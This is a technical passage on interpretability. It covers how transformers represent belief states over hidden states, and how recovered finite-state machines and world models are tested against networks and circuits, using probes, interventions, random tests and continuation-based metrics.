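In Othello, the moves so far determine the board exactly. In many other processes, the observed symbols give only partial information about a hidden state, so the best a predictor can do is track the probability of each state. Together, these probabilities are called a belief state.

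Consider a process with two hidden states, A and B. At each step it emits a symbol, which is "a" with probability 0.8 in state A and "b" with probability 0.8 in state B. It then stays in the same hidden state with probability 0.9. Let p be the probability that the process is in A just before it emits the next symbol. If that symbol is "a", Bayes' rule gives a revised probability q, and allowing for a possible change of state gives the new belief p′:

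q = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p))

p′ = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)

Starting from p = 0.5, one "a" gives q = 0.8 and p′ = 0.74. A second gives about 0.84.

| Symbols so far | Belief in A | Probability that the next symbol is "a" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| a | 0.740 | 0.644 |
| aa | 0.835 | 0.701 |
| aaa | 0.862 | 0.717 |
| ab | 0.433 | 0.460 |
| ba | 0.567 | 0.540 |

Each further "a" raises the belief to a new value, approaching a limit of about 0.872. Different beliefs give different predictions, so no FSM can predict this process perfectly. With long enough strings, the possible beliefs come as close as we like to every number between 0.128 and 0.872. A perfect predictor can therefore need a continuum of states even when the process has only two hidden states.

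An analyst can still build a good finite approximation, because old symbols gradually lose their influence. The number of states depends on how much error the analyst accepts, as with the tolerance Weiss and colleagues used to extract probabilistic automata.

### Belief states in the residual stream

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether transformers store these beliefs. Its main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief is three probabilities, one for each hidden state. They add up to 1, so we can draw the belief as a point in a triangle. The beliefs for all possible strings form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

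They trained a transformer only to predict the next symbol. They then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the three probabilities, and the mapped points formed the same fractal. A map fitted on 20% of the strings also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the strings and fitted the map again, it sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so the regression did not create the fractal by itself. The fractal became clearer during training.

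In Mess3, different beliefs give different predictions, so a network might get this result just by storing its next prediction. To test this, Shai and colleagues used another process, which repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their XOR. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle starts can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the beliefs read from the network matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect) much better than they matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31).

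No single layer contained all 36 beliefs in readable form, so the linear map had to use the activations from every layer. This makes sense for a network that needs only the next prediction at its last layer, but combining layers also gives the map many more numbers to fit. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) found a similar pattern on an artificial grammar, where the middle layers held the most abstract variables and later layers refined the prediction, so an analyst who probes only the last layer can miss the state.

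Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network computes its beliefs by Bayes' rule. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention makes a rougher calculation in parallel. It starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol, which leaves out how the symbols affect one another.

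In the two-state example, the latest "a" adds 0.24 to the starting value of 0.5. An "a" one step earlier adds 0.8 times as much, or 0.192, and one before that adds 0.154. After three "a"s the total is 1.086, which can't be a probability. The correct belief is 0.862, so a later part of the network has to correct the total. In transformers trained on Mess3, Piotrowski and colleagues found that the vectors after attention formed a fractal that their equations for separate corrections had predicted. The true belief fractal appeared only after the next part of the layer. An abstraction map fitted to the vectors after attention would therefore find a regular structure that is not the set of beliefs.

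Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, went further by editing a belief. Their training data consisted of groups of three symbols in random order, representing a cause and two effects. Each effect matches the cause with a fixed probability, such as 0.8, so two matching effects shift the log odds of the cause twice as much as one.

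The transformers had only 4,051 parameters. After attention, their activations took only three values, two for the direction of the evidence and one for disagreement between the two effects. There was no separate state for each strength of belief at that point. A later step, which rescales the vector to a standard length, strengthened the belief when both effects had appeared.

Mohammadpour and Franke then added different amounts of the belief direction to the activations. The predictions for the cause and for the remaining effect both changed, and the relation between them was close to what Bayes' rule requires. This is better evidence than an accurate probe, because a direction that only promoted one output symbol would not be expected to change the two predictions together. On combinations left out of training, the networks still combined the evidence in the right direction but gave too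 little weight to the second effect.

### Testing a four-state description

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) tested how well a small FSM describes a transformer that has to infer a hidden state. The training sequences came from a process with four hidden states and six symbols. The probabilities of moving between states were the same at all three difficulty levels, but the symbols revealed the state less clearly at the harder levels. At the easy level, three of the states each emitted their most likely symbol 72% to 78% of the time. This fell to between 35% and 65% at the medium level and to between 22% and 25% at the hard level. The fourth state was less distinctive at every level.

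X trained five two-layer transformers per level, stopping once the prediction loss was within 0.02 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) of the best possible. It then grouped one layer's activations into four clusters with k-means, and used some sequences with known hidden states to match each cluster to a state. On new sequences, X counted how often each cluster followed each of the others and compared the frequencies with the true transition probabilities.

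The transition error is the average over the four states i of

sum over j of T(i, j) ln(T(i, j) / R(i, j))

where T(i, j) is the true probability of moving from state i to state j and R(i, j) is the recovered one. A perfect match scores 0. A machine that moved to each of the four states with equal probability would score 0.367.

| Level | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
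| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.359 |

At the easy level, the transitions between the trained network's clusters are roughly correct, since shuffling the labels triples the error. But the untrained network does almost as well, and the difference of 0.006 over five runs could easily be chance. The four-state machine is a fair summary of the activations, but it isn't evidence that the transformer learned the machine, because the symbols reveal the state so clearly that the activations reflect it even when the weights are random.

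There is good evidence of learning only at the medium level, where training reduced the error in all five runs, by 0.049 on average. The error is still well above zero, so the recovered transitions only roughly match the true ones.

At the hard level, the clusters are no better than random labels. However, we can calculate from the symbol probabilities that knowing the hidden state exactly would improve predictions by only about 0.019 nats over always predicting the overall symbol frequencies. A transformer could therefore have met the stopping rule without using its input, so this result doesn't show that transformers can't form states when the evidence is weak.

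A linear probe would have made the results look better. It recovered the exact belief states well at all three levels, with an R² of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.78. But it had almost the same accuracy on the untrained networks, and a probe that saw only the last four symbols did as well or better. Clustering those four symbols gave transition errors between 0.78 and 1.03, far worse than random labels. So the recent symbols contained the information but did not form clusters that corresponded to the hidden states.

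If the clusters were the states of a machine, the previous cluster should be enough to predict the next one, and the cluster before that should add nothing. At the easy level, the previous cluster reduced the prediction loss by 0.104 nats, but the one before it reduced the loss by another 0.011, so the clusters only approximate machine states even where they fit best. The reductions were 0.032 and 0.005 nats at the medium level and essentially zero at the hard level.

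X also tried two interventions. In a donor swap, X replaced the activation vector at one position with the vector from another sequence. If the clusters are useful states, a donor from the same cluster should barely change the prediction. In state forcing, X replaced the vector with the centre of a cluster and compared the prediction with the true symbol probabilities for that hidden state. All the numbers below are differences between two sets of predicted probabilities, measured in the same way as the transition error:

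| Level | Swap, same cluster | Swap, different cluster | No forcing | Forcing, right centre | Forcing, wrong centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.009 | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.007 | 0.080 | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

At the easy and medium levels, the cluster strongly affects the prediction, and only the right centre moves it towards the target. At the hard level, the right and wrong centres improve the prediction equally, so the improvement does not depend on the state.

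In these interventions, X compared each edited vector only with the symbol probabilities at the same position, and did not check whether the network would then move to the right next state. The vectors also seem to come from the second and final layer. If so, the prediction depends only on that vector, and swapping it replaces one prediction with another. Such a swap can show that a cluster groups similar predictions, but not that the network uses the cluster in any further computation.

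The four clusters can't all correspond to beliefs in the four states, either. No hidden state leads to the fourth with a probability above 0.25, so an observer who predicts the next symbol before seeing it will never consider the fourth state the most likely. K-means still produced four clusters because X asked for four, and the matching step labeled one of them as the fourth state.

Results declined similarly with a second set of transition probabilities that doesn't have this problem, with errors of 0.158, 0.324 and 0.466. Random labels had an error of 0.408 there, so the hard-level clusters were worse than random. X also tried a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a combination of a few learned features. It barely changed the error at the easy level and increased it at the other two.

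The networks were small, and each was trained for at most 30 passes through 1,200 short sequences, so longer training might make the states clearer or remove them. X also supplied the true number of states and the labels used to match clusters to states. Neither is available for a language model trained on ordinary text. An analyst would have to propose the states without them, then check that recent words or an untrained network couldn't explain those states equally well.

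## Testing whether the recovered machine is right

Hardware researchers usually test a recovery tool on a design whose source code they have, and count how many of the designer's state flip-flops it finds. A trained network has no such source code to check against, so machine-learning researchers compare the network's behaviour with that of the extracted machine or of a machine they already know. Both kinds of score can be high for a wrong machine and low for a correct one.

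### Missed and extra flip-flops

A false negative is a state flip-flop the tool missed, and a false positive is a data flip-flop it labelled as state. Recall is the share of state flip-flops the tool found.

Recall, the share of state flip-flops a tool finds, doesn't measure how much of the machine is missing. Suppose a tool finds 75% of the state flip-flops in a 16-state controller. With binary encoding, it has three of the four bits, so the sixteen states merge into eight pairs. Each missed bit of a binary code can halve the number of states the analyst can tell apart. With one-hot encoding, the tool has twelve of the sixteen bits. Twelve states remain distinct, and only the other four merge, because each now appears as twelve 0s.

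False positives do less damage, but removing them can create false negatives. One of Brunner's clean-up procedures counts, for each candidate, how many of the others it has no path to or from. It removes the candidate with the highest count, then repeats this until every count is zero. Suppose the candidates are three state flip-flops and five data flip-flops, where the flip-flops within each group all influence each other but no path connects the two groups. Each state flip-flop has a count of five and each data flip-flop has a count of three, so the procedure removes all three state flip-flops and keeps the five data flip-flops.

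More than one set of flip-flops in a netlist can be treated as the state flip-flops, so researchers score tools against the designer's source code. The scores therefore measure agreement with the designer rather than faithfulness to the circuit. For example, a tool that finds three of the four state flip-flops in b11, the nine-state benchmark controller, has a recall of only 75%, even though those three bits form a complete eight-state machine with correct transitions.

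When the original machine is available, comparing whole machines avoids this problem. A program can check whether two DFAs are equivalent in polynomial time, as *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes. It starts both machines together, tries every input from each pair of states they can reach at the same time, and looks for a pair where one state accepts and the other rejects. Two 16-state machines have at most 256 such pairs. The comparison ignores how states are encoded, so a missed flip-flop counts against the tool only if missing it changes the recovered machine's behaviour.

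### Missing data and damaged netlists

Outsiders can check few of the published scores. Karadağ and colleagues tried to rerun the research in the 187 papers they surveyed. Only 31 papers had published code or data, in 30 separate collections, five of which were inaccessible. All 20 available tools ran, but 14 needed changes to their setup first. Eighteen papers had enough material for a test, and Karadağ and colleagues reproduced the key results of seven, or 4% of the survey.

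Most of the other eleven attempts failed because netlists, labelled data or scoring programs were missing, so these failures aren't evidence that the results were wrong. The survey also covers chip imaging and the decoding of FPGA configuration files, so the 4% isn't specific to state-machine recovery.

Almost all the netlist algorithms in the survey assume an error-free netlist. To get a netlist from most chips, analysts have to strip away the layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope, and use software to recognise the gates and wires. Each step can introduce errors.

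A single error in the netlist can change the recovered state machine without affecting any of the usual scores. Suppose that, in the idle-run-finish controller, the software mistakes the inverter that computes NOT d for a plain wire. A tool can still find both state flip-flops and compute every transition correctly from the damaged netlist. But the real controller waits in run until d is 1, while in the recovered graph it leaves run after one tick, moving to idle if d is 0 and to code 11 if d is 1. Karadağ and colleagues recommend adding realistic errors to benchmark netlists, which would show how often this happens.

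### What random tests can establish

To test an automaton extracted from a recurrent network, the analyst can run both on the same random strings and look for disagreements. This is also the simplest way to answer L*'s equivalence queries. Let e be the probability that the two disagree on a random string. The probability that they agree on m independent strings is then

(1 − e)^m

If the true error is larger than e, the probability of passing is even smaller. To make it at most 5%, the analyst needs

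m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e)

For e = 1%, this gives 299 tests. For e = 0.1%, it gives 2,995, so ten times the precision takes about ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence adds far fewer tests, and 459 are enough for 99% confidence that the error is below 1%. The confidence level is the minimum probability that the tests would expose a machine with a larger error, not the probability that this particular machine is right.

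The calculation covers one machine, chosen before the tests. L* may propose dozens, and each bad one has its own chance of passing. Angluin's 1987 paper deals with this by running more tests on each new hypothesis than on the one before. For 95% confidence overall, the analyst can allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first hypothesis, 1.25% on the second, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. With e = 1%, the tenth hypothesis needs 988 tests.

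The result also depends on how the analyst chooses the strings. The drifting parity network from the first section adds 0.01 to its hidden state at every step and is correct on all strings of fewer than 100 symbols. If each test string has a 10% chance of ending after each symbol, only about one string in 34,000 reaches 100 symbols, so the two-state parity machine has about a 99% chance of passing all 299 tests.

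Longer random strings barely help. The drift strengthens the hidden state when the count of 1s is even and weakens it when the count is odd, so the network makes an error only after about 100 more steps with an odd count than with an even one. A random string of 200 bits almost never produces that imbalance, but a single 1 followed by a hundred 0s does.

A machine with an error below 1% can also be useless. In the experiment by Cleeremans and colleagues, only 0.3% of the random strings were grammatical. A machine that rejects everything would disagree with their network on just those strings, and it would have a 41% chance of passing 299 tests. The guarantee would still hold, since 0.3% is less than 1%. An analyst can avoid this by testing acceptable and unacceptable strings separately.

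No algorithm can replace such tests with an exact comparison for every network. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied recurrent language models whose hidden units compute max(0, z) with unlimited precision. Such a network can simulate any Turing machine, because it can store a whole string of bits in the digits of one number. They proved that it is undecidable whether such a network and a given probabilistic automaton assign the same weight to every string, and whether a DFA accepts any string to which the network gives at least a chosen weight. Even on a finite set of strings, deciding equivalence is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. If the network's weights form a valid probability distribution, an algorithm can approximate the largest difference between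 the two models on any string, because all but finitely many strings are too improbable to matter. But this approximation is NP-hard even on a finite set of strings, and that result extends to LSTMs and to networks with finite precision. These are worst-case results, and particular networks can be easy to compare. For example, the proof of faithfulness takes a few lines for the first section's other parity network, which doesn't drift.

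### Testing a transformer by its continuations

A common test of a transformer trained to predict sequences checks whether the next symbol it rates most probable is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can do well on this test without tracking the state. In the paper's version of Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. With 1,000 rows, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full.

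By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, any two states of a minimal DFA have a continuation that one accepts and the other rejects, but it may be many symbols long. Vafa and colleagues therefore test whole continuations. They count a continuation as allowed if the model gives every symbol in it a probability above 1%.

- **Compression:** take two histories that reach the same state and let the model generate 30 continuations after the first. The model passes if it also allows all 30 after the second. As with a donor swap, this checks whether the two histories are interchangeable, but it uses only the outputs.
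- **Distinction:** take two histories that reach different states. Recall is the share of the shortest separating continuations, legal after the first history but not the second, that the model also allows only after the first. Precision is the share of continuations allowed by the model only after the first that really are legal only there.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" tests transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route gives a starting point, a destination and a list of directions, such as north or southwest. The map has 4,580 intersections, and a state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states. One training set contained shortest routes, another shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third random walks.

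| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models almost always chose a legal turn, and a linear probe could usually read the taxi's position, but none did well on compression. The random-walk model scored 1.00 with one-turn continuations, so its failures appeared only with longer ones.

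Detours show why this matters in practice. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of each model's turns with random legal ones, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination. The shortest-route model completed 99% of its routes without detours, 69% with detours at 1% of turns and 8% with detours at 10%. The random-walk model still completed 97% with detours at half of all turns and 74% at three quarters. That 74% fell to 51% when each detour was the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability, instead of a random one.

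The two Othello models scored very differently. Othello-GPT, the transformer from the previous section, which was trained on random legal games, scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. It also finished at least 96% of games legally at every detour rate. A model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and random detours at 10% of moves reduced the share of games it finished legally to 5%.

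The 1% threshold may be unfair to the championship model. Strong players avoid some legal moves, so a good predictor of their games should give those moves a very low probability, and the test then counts them as forbidden. The order of moves may also contain clues about the players that the board position does not. But neither point explains the detour failures, where the model's top choice was illegal.

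Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. A state is the set of seating arrangements consistent with the statements so far. The models solved 77% to 100% of the puzzles whose statements determined every seat. Their compression scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.53, and GPT-4, which solved every puzzle, scored 0.21. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

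### A faithful map with an unreliable position

The compression test is strict because one failure among 30 continuations fails the whole pair. By the sampling formula above, a model that wrongly rejects 2.3% of continuations passes about half the time, since 0.977^30 is about 0.5. A score of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that the model confuses half of its states. Real failures probably cluster in certain places, so the 2.3% figure isn't an estimate for the taxi model.

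The low score was partly due to short training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the same random walks for six passes instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. Their standard transformer scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85% of routes that had random detours at three quarters of turns.

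They then added a second training objective, in which a small network predicts the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current one and the next symbol. This encourages the transformer to develop a state with an update rule, which it otherwise lacks. The compression score rose to 0.71, and the share of detour routes completed rose to 95%. Another method, which trains the model to predict several symbols ahead, had a compression score of only 0.32 but completed 87% of the detour routes, slightly more than the standard transformer. The two measures can therefore rank models differently. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also reports that a change in training improved both measures, though with detours at only 1% of turns.

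In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked for a map inside the original random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the activations recorded there and subtracted the overall average to get a direction for it. These directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. When they replaced the current intersection's direction with that of another intersection next to the destination, the model chose the right move from the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It did so in 8% when they used the directions of random intersections instead.

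They also tested transitions, which most probing studies leave out. They inserted an intersection's direction, fed in a move, and ranked intersections by how much their directions grew. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%.

Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories from the compression test. The model represented the correct shared intersection after both histories in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors came later in the ride. When the researchers kept the histories fixed and moved the destination further away, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The signal for the current intersection weakens late in a long ride and far from the destination. Intersections with similar directions then interfere with it, and the model may choose a turn that is legal somewhere else.

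Adding the correct intersection's direction after every move raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of routes completed despite adversarial detours from 63% to 72%. Position errors therefore explain some of the failures, but the scores stayed well below 1, so there may be other causes.

The two studies are compatible. Vafa and colleagues count the true machine as recovered only if the model allows exactly the same continuations, and it doesn't. Beckmann and colleagues show that the street map in the model's activations is mostly accurate, but that the model sometimes loses track of its position. An analyst could therefore read the streets from the activations, but would also need to know when the model loses track of its position to predict its routes.

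### Learning a new task from few examples

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test whether a trained model uses the proposed states when it learns something new. They give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and train the model further on a small set of labelled histories. They repeat this with many random labellings and compare the model's predictions for other histories. If the model generalises by state, it should predict the same label for histories that lead to the same state, and often different labels for histories that lead to different states.

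One of their tasks is a row of five squares. A symbol moves a marker left, moves it right or leaves it in place, and moves off either end are illegal. In the results below, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative:

| Transformer | Same state, same label | Different states, different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Five squares, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Five squares, trained to predict moves | 0.48 | 0.68 |
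| Othello, no earlier training | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello, trained to predict moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Training the transformer to predict legal Othello moves did not make it better at treating equal boards alike, and made it worse at telling different boards apart. On the five squares, an LSTM trained to predict moves did much better than the transformer, scoring 0.78 and 0.92.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models group states by their legal next moves. The three middle squares all allow the same three symbols, so a model can predict a legal next move without distinguishing between them. It must distinguish between them to predict which moves will be legal after that, since two moves to the left are legal from the fourth square but not from the second. On both tasks, every type of model gave more similar labels to different states with the same legal moves than to states with different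 legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions. But the individual intersections remained distinguishable within each group, so grouping alone doesn't show that a model has merged the states.

The probe changes the model's weights, so it measures what the model learns easily, which can differ from what the model already computes. The edits to Othello-GPT showed that a transformer can use the board to choose its moves, but such a transformer could still rely on other information when it learns random labels.

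Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to a system with continuous states. They trained a transformer on simulated planets, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. But when they trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a different, nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace this failure to the setup. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs. Their transformers fitted ellipses to the past orbit when the attention window was long, but represented the forces when it was short. Over short time steps, a planet's last two positions are enough to determine the next, so the short window gave the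 model the current state but no long history to fit a curve to.
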